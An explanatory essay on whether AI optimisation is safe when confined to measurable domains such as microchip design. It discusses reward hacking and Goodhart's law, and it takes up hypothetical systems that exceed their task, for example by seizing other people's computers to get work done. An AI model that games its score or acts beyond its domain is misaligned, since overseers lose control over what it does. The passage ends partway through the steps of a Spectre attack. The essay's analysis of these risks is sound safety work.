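# Restricting AI optimisation to narrow, measurable domains such as microchip design

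## The proposal and the argument behind it

Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do well is search. A chess program looks for the move most likely to win, and a program for designing microchips looks for an arrangement of parts that needs little wire. As these searches grow more powerful, some people propose using AI only on problems where engineers can measure success, such as making a chip faster or less power-hungry. They would not use it on problems where someone must first write down what people value, such as making a population happier. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It offers a way around one of the field's oldest difficulties, which is that nobody knows how to state human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them.

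### Scores, values and proxies

Optimisation is a search for the option that scores highest on a stated measure. The formula that assigns the scores is called the objective function, where "objective" means "goal" rather than "impartial". *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk by the then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the idea with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program whose score depends on whether the cauldron is full. The program estimates the score each available action would lead to and picks an action with a high estimate. The broom keeps fetching water even after the cauldron overflows.

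Soares gives two causes. The first is that Mickey's formula leaves out everything else he cares about, such as a dry floor. The second is that the program maximises an expected score, so even when there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the cauldron is full, another bucket can still raise that score. A goal that looked small therefore has no stopping point. Soares quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who described the first cause more generally. When the score depends on only some of the variables, the search will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

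A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much someone values them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses an ordinary purchase to explain why such a ranking is hard to write down. A buyer may care about price, safety, reliability, beauty, sustainability and much else. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, the buyer would have no number for elegance and no way to decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times. People also act on most of their values without being aware of it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points to experiments in which people's choices systematically break the consistency rules that a utility function requires, so even one person may have no coherent ranking to write down, however well they know their own values.

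The two kinds of function have the same mathematical form. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists objective functions, loss functions and reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions, and for a computer they are all formulas that assign a number to an option. The difference that matters for the proposal is the source of that number, since a meter can measure a chip's power draw but only a person's judgement can put a value on a year of schooling.

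People usually optimise a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what they value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once people optimise it. When universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, they get more papers, but Heylighen argues that these have less substance. A similar problem in AI is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task.

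Whether optimising a proxy goes wrong depends on the proxy's errors. Let G be the true worth of an option, M its score, and ξ = M − G the amount by which the score overstates its worth. One way to model stronger optimisation is to keep only the best-scoring fraction α of options and shrink α towards zero. Maier and colleagues summarise results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on whether M and G stay correlated within that fraction. This depends mainly on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how rare extreme values are. If extreme worth is more common than extreme overstatement, the top scorers are mostly good options and further search still helps. As the tail of ξ gets heavier relative to that of G, the top group fills up with options that merely look good. At first the correlation falls towards zero and more search gains nothing. With a heavier tail still, the correlation becomes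 negative. As the score rises, true worth then falls, in some cases without any lower limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and they are hard to apply to human values because nobody can work out the tail of ξ without a formula for G.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of a score that leaves things out. Someone instructs a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it finds ways to turn every available material into paperclips, including people. This is a subjective-value failure, a bad result that arises because the quantity optimised differs from what people value. Heylighen thinks the story is wildly improbable, arguing that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would need a broad set of values just to tell relevant steps from irrelevant ones. But he accepts that reward hacking is a real problem.

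The number of paperclips in the story is about as easy to measure as any quantity. The forum post *We cannot directly choose an AGI’s utility function* quotes Bostrom's remark that a goal like this would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values. A clean measure therefore makes a goal easy to specify, but the proposal needs further premises to show that it also makes the goal safe.

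### What the proposal says, and who holds it

The proposal is to let AI optimise chip efficiency and similar measurable quantities, but not anything whose worth depends on a utility function. The argument is that if subjective-value failures come from writing values down wrongly, people can avoid them by choosing tasks that do not require writing values down. Microchips are the usual example. Two laboratories that test the same chip under the same conditions should get nearly the same reading, and engineers can test one block separately and repeat the test as often as they like. A trial lawyer, by contrast, gets only a few verdicts a year, and each depends on the judge, the jury and the facts of the case. In the notation above, a finished chip lets engineers measure something close to G and find out how large ξ was.

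No author seems to have published the proposal in exactly this form. Several hold parts of it.

Heylighen's diagnosis is close to the proposal's. He accepts numerical optimisation in "highly restricted contexts", such as some engineering decisions, where the options and criteria are few and people can quantify cost, weight or energy consumption. Even there, he writes, the calculated choice is rarely better than an experienced expert's. Unlike the proposal, he does not recommend confining AI to these contexts. For open-ended tasks he trusts a different kind of AI, large language models with added guardrails, and he believes these models have absorbed human values from their training texts.

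The distinction is older than the proposal. KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch* (2016) contrasts chess and Go, where the goal is simply to win, with the many real settings in which no one can say what the objective function should be. It describes what AI developers are able to do and doesn't advise them to leave anything alone. *A SENSIBLY DESIGNED MIND WOULD NOT RESOLVE ALL ORTHOGONAL METRICS*, a forum discussion, borrows a maxim from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which is to use a complex model for a simple, well-defined problem and simple rules of thumb for a messy one with many unknowns. The discussion concludes that nobody should try to control advanced AI by finding a complex utility function. This comes closest to the proposal's two-way split, but it recommends simple rules for messy problems rather than putting them off limits. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*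 (2025) draws a similar line for safety methods. Hard-coded rules and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) work in well-defined tasks of limited scope, but in open-ended domains an advanced system may find cases that the rules did not foresee.

Soares gives the clearest statement of the safety motive. He argues that reducing the risk of accidents means starting with goals of limited scope and leaving the whole of morality for later. He also mentions, as one avenue for research, limiting a system's capabilities to a small set of "whitelisted" domains, specifically to exclude reasoning about whether its operators are going to shut it down. The STEM AI idea and Eric Drexler's proposals would impose a comparable restriction through system design, and some bills and draft treaties would do so through law.

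A similar restriction also exists in industry, for reasons unrelated to safety. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that proposes candidate programs, receives a score for each, and builds on the better ones. *Quantify the optimization target*, a Google Cloud guide for its users, explains that AlphaEvolve can search on a problem only if a program can score every candidate without human involvement. The guide also describes how to meet this requirement when quality is a matter of taste. An expert compares pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each, a statistical model learns to predict the picks, and its prediction becomes the score. A fully automatic score can therefore still depend on one person's preferences.

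Others start from the same difficulty but draw different conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that because people often cannot state their objectives, machines should be obliged to pursue those objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are. He would change how machines treat their goals without restricting the domains they work in. Maier and colleagues want to limit how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI models, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity, whereas the proposal would limit the domains in which AI is optimised.

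### The five premises

It is one thing to say that some tasks have clear scores and another to conclude that powerful AI is safe on those tasks and should stay on them. Getting from the first to the second takes five premises:

1. Some domains have a value that is objective.
2. The score used in such a domain tracks that value under strong optimisation.
3. A system set to work in the domain stays there.
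4. Success in the domain does no harm elsewhere.
5. A rule can separate such domains from the rest and leave enough of AI's benefit.

The premise that the domain has an **objective value** can be read in a strong or a weak sense. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017) sets out the strong sense, in which an objective value holds regardless of any particular agent's preferences, and names life, freedom and privacy as candidates. Few people would claim that a low electricity bill is valuable in that sense. The weak sense is enough for the argument: people who disagree about a great deal else can agree on which of two results is better, and can measure which one they have. The premise rules out a value judgement hidden inside the score. When several quantities matter, Google Cloud suggests that users begin with a weighted sum such as w1·A − w2·L − w3·M, and somebody has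 to choose the weights. If choosing them for a chip requires a view about whose needs count for more, then chip design also depends on a utility function, and the proposal would forbid it.

One premise of the argument is that the score holds up when a system optimises it, which rules out Goodhart's law and reward hacking. A domain can fail this premise even when everyone agrees on what is valuable, because the search may run on a stand-in that is easier to compute. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) contains an exact counterpart to this premise. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy ranks one way of behaving above another while the true measure ranks them the other way round. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, the proxy ranks a clean attic (1 point)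 above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 points), although the second is worth twice as much. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the score still omits the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the options include every possible mixture of behaviours, a proxy will always rank some pair of options in the opposite order to the true measure, unless the two rank everything identically or one of them is constant. They apply this to the hope that a reward for a narrow task might leave people's broader values unharmed, and conclude that such a reward will always be hackable with respect to those values. They acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, since it counts reversals that no search would ever reach. For a finite set of behaviours, a non-trivial safe proxy always exists, though the designer may not have picked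 it.

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a paper on automating the discovery of chip architectures, acknowledges that a system told to maximise a standard benchmark could produce designs that score well on it but perform poorly in use. As a first defence, it proposes optimising speed, delay, power and cost together, arguing that gaming one usually worsens another. It also proposes testing designs on varied real workloads, monitoring whether customers save money, and keeping a human decision before manufacture. The premise holds if such defences keep working as the search gets stronger.

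The argument assumes that the system will act only within its domain. Even if the score perfectly measures what developers want, a capable system might raise it by acting outside the task, as the broom does when it uses every spare resource to make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal can contain subprocesses that maximise other things, such as memory use, and that these may be open-ended. Training also may not install the goal that developers specify. Maier and colleagues list three sources of error that separate a trained model from its objective function: the model cannot represent every solution, it learns from a finite sample, and the training procedure stops short of the best answer. The premise rules out all of these possibilities. The argument needs it because a system could design an excellent chip and still do harm,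 for example by seizing other people's computers to do the work.

The argument assumes that success in a narrow domain causes no harm elsewhere. But a faster and cheaper processor makes many other activities faster and cheaper, including some that the proposal would keep away from AI. Any resulting harm would come from the chip working as promised, so it could not be prevented by improving the score or how well the system follows instructions.

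**A workable rule.** The fifth premise is that a company or regulator can tell which side of the line a new task falls on, and that the permitted domains hold enough of what people want from AI for the restriction to be worthwhile. Without it, the first four premises could all be true of chip design and still yield no policy. "Allow only tasks with an automatic score" is a simple rule, but the AlphaEvolve procedure for turning an expert's taste into a number would satisfy it. A stricter rule may permit too little. Heylighen names theorem proving, coding and chess as well-structured problems where more computing power helps greatly, and says that most human decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other things whose behaviour is uncertain. If he is right, a strict rule excludes a great deal.

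A defender could also make the weaker claim that AI optimisation is safer in measured domains than in open-ended ones. The first four premises would then only need to hold better in measured domains than elsewhere, not without exception. This claim would support using AI in measured domains first, but not a guarantee that every use there is safe.

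## How microchips are designed and scored

The argument for chip design as a safe domain is that engineers can check much of the work. They can simulate a chip before it is made, prove that two versions of a circuit do the same thing, add up the delay along every path a signal can take, and measure the finished chip on a bench. Most of these checks use tools separate from whatever produced the design, so an AI system's designs have to pass the same tests as an engineer's.

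Chip companies also have strong commercial reasons to check their designs. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Sending a design to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars each time, and engineers cannot patch a fault in silicon the way they patch software. Verification, which means confirming that a design behaves as it should, often accounts for more than half of total spending.

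### From specification to finished chip

Krishna and his co-authors work at Verkor, a company that built an AI agent to design chips from start to finish. As a trial, they gave it a small processor core to design, which is a convenient example of the whole design process.

A design starts with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do and how well. Verkor's 219-word specification required a core that runs a basic version of RISC-V, an open instruction set, and works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors. Architects can compare possible specifications by simulating typical workloads, but people decide which one to build.

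Engineers next describe the logic in a language such as Verilog. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, defines how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock tick. A logic simulator runs the code on test programs, and engineers compare the results with those of a reference model. They also measure coverage, the share of the design that the tests have exercised. Verkor's agent used Spike, a software simulator of RISC-V, as its reference. In one test the third result should have gone to storage register x2, but the new core wrote to x5. The agent traced the fault to a jump instruction. The core had already fetched the instruction after the jump and carried it out instead of discarding it.

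A synthesis tool then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and other components with the connections between them. The tool picks gates from a library that gives the size, delay and power use of each one, so it can estimate all three for the whole design. These estimates are the first figures for power, performance and area (PPA), the main measures engineers use to judge a chip. Power is the electricity the chip draws, in watts. Performance usually means how fast its clock can run or how much work it completes per second. Area is the silicon it occupies, which matters because more small chips fit on each wafer. The three often conflict, since a faster gate tends to be larger and use more power.

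Physical design turns the netlist into a layout. It begins with macro placement, in which engineers or their software position the large blocks, such as memories. A placement program then arranges the standard cells, the small logic gates that fill the remaining space and can number in the millions. The program estimates how much wire the layout will need, how tightly the components are packed, and where the wires will be too crowded. A routing program then draws the wires across several layers of metal and reports their actual length and any places where they do not fit.

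Once the wires are drawn, engineers can run the final checks on timing, power and manufacturability. When a check fails, they may have to go back several steps. Verkor's agent revised its RTL after reading timing reports on the finished layout. The company stopped the run after 12 hours. By then, the best version of the core ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the target, with a CoreMark score of 3,261 and an area of 2,809 square micrometres. Krishna and colleagues compare its speed to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011.

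Engineers then send the layout file to the factory, a step they call tape-out. The factory measures test structures on each wafer to check that the manufacturing process is within its limits. Test machines then feed input patterns to each finished chip and reject any that give wrong outputs. Engineers also measure speed and power at a range of voltages and temperatures. Verkor's core did not reach these last two stages. Its layout uses ASAP7, a model of a 7-nanometre process that researchers created for study and that no factory runs.

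### Half-perimeter wirelength

During placement there are no wires to measure, and routing every candidate layout would take too long. Placement programs therefore use a quick estimate, half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). A net is a group of pins that a wire must join. For each net, the program finds the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

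Suppose a net has pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4). The smallest box that contains them is 3 wide and 4 high, so the HPWL is 3 + 4 = 7. If the program moves the third pin down to (1,2), the box shrinks to 3 by 2 and the HPWL falls to 5. The program scores the layout by adding up the HPWLs of all the nets.

The estimate is exact in this example. Chip wires run horizontally and vertically, and wires of length 2, 2 and 3 that meet at (1,1) connect the original three pins with 7 units in total. A net with more pins can need more wire than the half-perimeter of its box, and any wire may have to go around a crowded area. Even so, *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes HPWL as the standard proxy for the wiring a layout will need and a crucial metric for PPA. Long wires slow signals down and take more energy to drive.

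### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip is Google's system for macro placement. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) treat placement as a game in which each move positions one macro, and train the system by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. There are 1,000! ways to place 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 cells, which is more than 10^2,500.

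Each game goes as follows:

1. The program divides the chip area into a grid, on average about 30 cells by 30, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest.
2. It assembles the state, a description of the position so far. This includes the netlist, the size, type and location of the components, and the macro to place next.
3. It rules out every grid cell where the macro would overlap another or where components would fill more than 60 per cent of the space. A neural network assigns a probability to each remaining cell, and the program draws one. That choice is the action.
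4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has placed every macro. All moves before the last earn a reward of zero.
5. A simpler method positions the standard cells, which the program has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull linked clusters together and pushes overlapping ones apart.
6. The program scores the complete layout and updates the neural network.

The reward for a layout p of a netlist g is:

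R(p, g) = −Wirelength(p, g) − λ · Congestion(p, g) − γ · Density(p, g)

The minus signs reflect that less of each quantity is better. Wirelength is based on HPWL, but the formula in the 2021 paper adds 1 to the box's width and height, so the example above would give 9 instead of 7. It also scales up the estimate for nets with many pins to make it more accurate. Congestion is the share of the available wiring space that the layout would use, averaged over the most crowded 10 per cent of grid cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.01.

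Designers want to improve power and timing, but the formula includes neither. The paper calls the output of a commercial design tool, which reports both, the "true reward". Such a tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout, whereas training requires scoring tens of thousands of layouts, ideally within a few milliseconds each. The researchers chose wirelength because it is quick to compute and correlates with power and timing.

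Google later released an open-source version called Circuit Training, which Mirhoseini and Goldie (2022) presented to other chip designers in *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement*. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) points out that Circuit Training's weights differ from those in the original paper. *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, a guide from the American research institute TILOS, lists the weights in the code and another set that Google engineers said they used internally. It also gives the three costs for one layout of Ariane, an open-source processor: 0.050 for wirelength, 0.985 for congestion and 0.756 for density. Applying each set of weights to these costs shows how much the total depends on wirelength.

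| Weights | Wirelength | Congestion (λ) | Density (γ) | Wirelength's share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 74% |
| Open-source release | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | about 4% |
| Google's internal flow, according to TILOS | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 5% |

The first row is only a rough guide because the paper and the code calculate the three costs slightly differently. Whether choosing the weights involves a value judgement is relevant to the first premise of the argument.

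Once the weights are fixed, however, the score leaves little room for disagreement. The TILOS researchers wrote their own version of the cost functions, with feedback from Google's engineers, and ran it on two test cases. Every figure matched Google's to within one ten-millionth.

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested whether the proxy had led to good layouts for five blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for AI calculations. They kept AlphaChip's macro positions, let a commercial tool place the standard cells, and compared the results with layouts that Google's engineers had refined over several months. According to the paper, a layout is unusable if its slowest signal arrives much more than 150 picoseconds late or if congestion exceeds 1 per cent. Both sets of layouts met these limits on all five blocks.

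The other measurements were more mixed. On the second block, AlphaChip's layout took up 16 per cent less area than the engineers' and used 12 per cent less power, but its total delay beyond the timing target was 170 nanoseconds, against 98 for theirs. The paper says that no single metric captures the quality of a placement, and it reports all of these measurements.

Other researchers dispute the claim that AlphaChip outperforms existing methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defend it in *That Chip Has Sailed*. Google has continued to use the system. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it has laid out more of the chip with each new TPU generation. Ricursive Intelligence (2026), which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded, says Google has used AlphaChip in four generations so far.

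AlphaChip fits the proposal well. It can only pick a grid cell, and engineers can evaluate the layout with tools that were not used to train AlphaChip.

### How AlphaEvolve changed a circuit

AlphaChip decides where components go but doesn't change the logic. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that improves programs by trying changes and scoring the results, can change the logic because engineers write it as code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the system rewrote part of the Verilog code for a TPU circuit that does arithmetic for matrix multiplication. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes.

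The rewrite removed unnecessary bits. A circuit can have such bits if, for example, its designer allows 10 bits for the product of two 4-bit numbers. The largest possible product is 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in 8 bits, so the top two bits are always zero. Removing them saves wires and gates without affecting any answer.

Google required verification that the new version still worked correctly, and its chip designers confirmed the change before adding it to an upcoming TPU. The practical gain was modest because synthesis tools later in the design flow found the same saving on their own. AI had also designed arithmetic circuits before. The electronics site ALLPCB reports that Nvidia's Hopper processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

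Google DeepMind does not name the verification methods it used. The standard method for a rewrite of this kind is formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. The checking program connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and adds a comparison that produces a 1 whenever their outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

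Ordinary testing cannot establish this. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. The solver works by reasoning about the structure of the circuits instead of testing every input. Multipliers are still hard for general-purpose solvers, so engineers often divide them into smaller parts and prove each part separately.

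An equivalence proof also does not show that the original circuit was correct, since an equivalent rewrite contains any mistake the original did. Engineers can use formal methods to prove other properties, such as that two units never write to the same memory location at once, but these proofs cover only the properties someone thought to write down.

An optimiser's design must pass the correctness check before its area counts. A search that saves area by deleting a bit the circuit needs gains nothing, because the altered design fails the check.

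### What the other checks establish

Static timing analysis checks whether signals arrive on time. The program adds up the delays of the gates and wires along each path between storage elements and subtracts the total from the time allowed. The result is called slack, and it is negative when the signal is late. Verkor's target of 1.6 GHz allows 625 picoseconds per clock cycle, while the 1.48 GHz it achieved corresponds to about 676. At the target speed, the slowest path would have been about 51 picoseconds late. The analysis covers every path and requires no test inputs. Its accuracy depends on the factory's delay figures, so engineers repeat it for different temperatures, voltages and variations in manufacturing.

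Design-rule checking compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires. The factory should be able to print a layout that passes, but the layout could still describe the wrong circuit. Another program therefore works out the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist to find errors such as missing connections or wires that touch by mistake.

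Engineers run all of these checks on a model of the chip. Measuring the finished chip tests whether that model is accurate. If a layout with an excellent wirelength score uses too much power, the measurements will show it. But these measurements come only after the company has paid for manufacture, and they cover only the chips, programs and conditions that the engineers tried.

### Results from 2026

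AI systems now work on far more of the design flow than placement, and most of the recent ones rely on general-purpose language models. Some of the resulting designs have passed more of the checks than others.

The best-documented case in manufactured silicon is Jalapeño, OpenAI's own AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, using AI to explore design options, improve arithmetic circuits and help with verification. Humans remained responsible for the overall architecture. OpenAI says AI-assisted designs beat human baselines by 56 per cent for one type of multiplier, 21 per cent for a unit that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10 per cent for an accumulator, and also cut the area of the chip's matrix units by 10 per cent. All of the figures come from the company, and the article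 presents the first three as gains in PPA (power, performance and area) without specifying which of these improved.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation, but it gives no measurements. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), the founders of Ricursive Intelligence say that AlphaChip once produced a ring-shaped arrangement that surprised engineers and then proved to work better.

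If these accounts are accurate, they strengthen the case for using AI optimisation in chip design. The engineers could test the design, so they did not need to share the system's reasoning or find the design natural. A strange proposal from a machine is much harder to judge where no test exists.

Academic groups publish more detail, usually with smaller gains and without manufacturing a chip. Uchendu and colleagues used Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, to guide existing placement programs. In each round, the placement program first produces eight layouts on its own. Gemini then receives images of earlier layouts with their scores and suggests regions for the macros, and the program produces eight more layouts using these suggestions. With one learning-based placer, HPWL improved on nine of ten benchmarks, by more than 32 per cent in the best case. With DREAMPlace, a leading conventional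 placer, it improved on all eight benchmarks, but by at most 4.4 per cent. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on which program Gemini is guiding.

*VPR-Evolve* (2026) applies language-model agents to the software that lays out designs on FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture. The agents rewrite the software's source code to suit a particular design, and each version must complete a full run before it gets a score. Across five test designs, the agents reduced the delay of the slowest path by up to 9.8 per cent and wirelength by up to 18.1 per cent. The combined score, which also counts running time, improved by at most 2.7 per cent.

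FPGAs also give researchers a cheap way to test a processor on real hardware. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor while a human set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. The log for the agents that did the work lists 115 simulations, 40 complete FPGA implementations and 4 runs on a physical board. The team relied mostly on fast tests and saved the most realistic one, the physical board, for a few designs.

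Architect Labs claims that AI generated and verified the logic for its Redwood chip in under two weeks, after two people wrote the specification, Tom's Hardware reports. So far Redwood runs only on an FPGA. The company also claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, but that figure is a projection for a version that nobody has manufactured.

### Tasks without such checks

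If a city asked an AI system to write a policy on rents instead, the system could produce a draft as easily as it produces Verilog. An accountant could confirm that the budget adds up, and a lawyer could look for conflicts with existing law. But no counterpart to Spike can supply the correct policy for comparison, and no equivalence checker can show that a reworded clause will have the same effect on tenants.

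If the city tests the policy in practice, it may wait years to see how much housing gets built, and it cannot rerun those years under a different rule. It could try the policy in randomly chosen districts, but that would give it only a handful of results, while AlphaChip's training uses tens of thousands. Landlords and tenants, unlike transistors, also change their behaviour once they know the rule.

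If rents fall by 5 per cent and builders put up 10 per cent fewer homes under a housing policy, current tenants and people looking for a home may disagree about whether it worked, even with complete data.

One stage of chip design, the specification, resembles this. Verkor could confirm its core's clock rate and CoreMark score to several digits, but none of its tools could establish whether CoreMark was the right thing to maximise.

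## Whether chip efficiency is free of value judgements

The argument's first premise is that some domains have an objective value. Deciding what a chip should maximise tests this premise. People who call chip efficiency objective may mean that engineers can measure it, that everyone agrees on what it is worth, or that it leaves out nothing that matters.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Two buyers can agree on how much power a chip uses and still disagree about how much that matters to them. They can also agree on the value of everything in the score and both be harmed by something it leaves out. Happiness poses a different problem, since nearly everyone values it but nobody can measure it well.

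For chips, the claim about measurement is the easiest to defend, because power, speed and area are physical quantities. Agreement and completeness are harder.

### How much a watt is worth

Suppose a company has to choose between two designs. Design A has a performance of 1.00 and draws 100 watts. Design B has a performance of 0.90 and draws 75 watts. One way to choose is to subtract a penalty for power:

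score = performance − w × watts

A scores 1.00 − 100w and B scores 0.90 − 75w. The scores are equal when 0.10 = 25w, which gives w = 0.004. A wins when w is below 0.004 and B wins when it is above. The formula is a small utility function. Instruments measure the performance and the watts, but a person has to choose w, which is how much performance they would give up to save one watt.

A data-centre operator could work out w from its electricity bill. Over four years of continuous use, B saves 876 kilowatt-hours, worth about $88 at 10 cents each and $263 at 30 cents. If A's extra performance is worth $150 to the operator, the operator should choose A at the lower price and B at the higher one. For a phone, w depends on how much the owner minds charging it.

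Some comparisons need no weight. A design with a performance of 0.85 at 90 watts is slower than B and uses more power, so anyone who cares only about these two quantities will prefer B. Discarding all such designs leaves the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without a loss on another. AlphaEvolve's removal of unneeded bits from Google's TPU circuit was meant to improve the circuit without making it worse on any measure.

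Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, explain the Pareto front with a shopper who refuses to compare apples with oranges. If he can afford five of each, he has no reason to buy four apples and five oranges. But he can also afford one apple and nine oranges, and optimisation gives him no way to choose between that and five of each. "Choosing is a moral process, not a computational one," they write. "Moral" seems a strong word for preferring a laptop that runs cool to one that runs fast, but they are right that calculation alone can't choose between options on the front.

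The form of the score also affects the result. Design C has a performance of 0.94 at 90 watts. It is on the Pareto front, because A uses more power and B is slower. But A beats C whenever w is below 0.006, and B beats C whenever w is above about 0.0027, so at least one of them beats C at every value of w. A buyer who wants the fastest design that uses no more than 90 watts would still choose C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
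|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance − 0.002 × watts | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | A |
| Performance − 0.006 × watts | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | B |
| Performance per watt | 0.0100 | 0.0120 | 0.0104 | B |
| Performance cubed per watt | 0.0100 | 0.0097 | 0.0092 | A |
| Fastest at 90 watts or less | over the limit | 0.90 | 0.94 | C |

Performance per watt rates a chip with half the speed and half the power of another as equally good, and many buyers would disagree. A tiny chip with a performance of 0.10 at 5 watts would beat all three designs on this measure. The measure can look neutral because it has no visible weight.

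Engineers use several of these rules. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, another guide for AlphaEvolve users, suggests turning one goal into a limit and optimising the other, as an alternative to a weighted sum. Users can also repeat the search with different limits to trace the front. The guide's example is a shop's stock, but chip designers work in similar ways. AlphaChip's reward is a weighted sum, and Verkor's specification combined a limit with a score to maximise.

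Some of these choices can still be made after manufacture. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit consortium that maintains standard computer benchmarks. In the notes to one server result, SPEC (2023) records that the tester had set the machine to prioritise performance "at the cost of additional power usage". Another owner could set the same machine to save power.

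### Which programs the score counts

Measuring performance also requires choosing weights, because a processor is only fast or slow at running particular programs. Suppose processor P scores 125 at compressing files and 75 at editing video, while Q scores 95 and 100. P has the higher average, 100 against 97.5. If video counts twice as much as compression, Q wins by 98.3 to 91.7. Q also wins with equal weights, by 97.5 to 96.8, if the tester uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. SPEC uses geometric means for its overall processor scores.

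Once buyers rely on a benchmark, companies have a reason to tune their products to it. In a recent case, the benchmarking group SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, had sped up SPEC's xalancbmk test with an optimisation based on advance knowledge of the test's code and data. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results, mostly for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. SPEC kept those results in its database as a historical record but said it would publish no more that used the optimisation.

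The tuning was in the software, and the machines did run the test as fast as reported, but the speed would not carry over to most other programs. SPEC objected that the compiler's trick had "narrow applicability". Deciding how narrow was too narrow required a judgement about what the benchmark is for. That judgement is modest, though, and buyers who disagree with it can still look up the old results.

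Keeping the scores for different programs separate would avoid having to weight them, but it can lead to worse results. Google Cloud warns that giving AlphaEvolve a separate score for each of five benchmarks can make it overfit, finding solutions that suit some of those benchmarks and work less well elsewhere. Solutions found using a single summed score carried over better to new benchmarks.

### What Spectre and Meltdown revealed

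Engineers usually know when they are choosing a weight or a benchmark, but they may not notice when they leave something out. Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, came from something processor designers had overlooked.

Fetching a value from memory can take several hundred clock cycles. For decades, fast processors have avoided waiting by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it, a technique called speculative execution. A right guess saves time, and after a wrong one the processor throws away the results and returns to a saved checkpoint, so the program gets the correct answer either way. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that people had therefore assumed wrong guesses did not affect security.

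But the processor undoes only part of its work. Data that it fetched because of a wrong guess stays in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can tell what is in the cache by timing its own reads. One form of Spectre uses this as follows:

1. A victim program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading from it. The attacker makes many valid requests, and the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
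2. The attacker removes the list's length from the cache, then requests a position outside the list where the victim keeps a secret byte.
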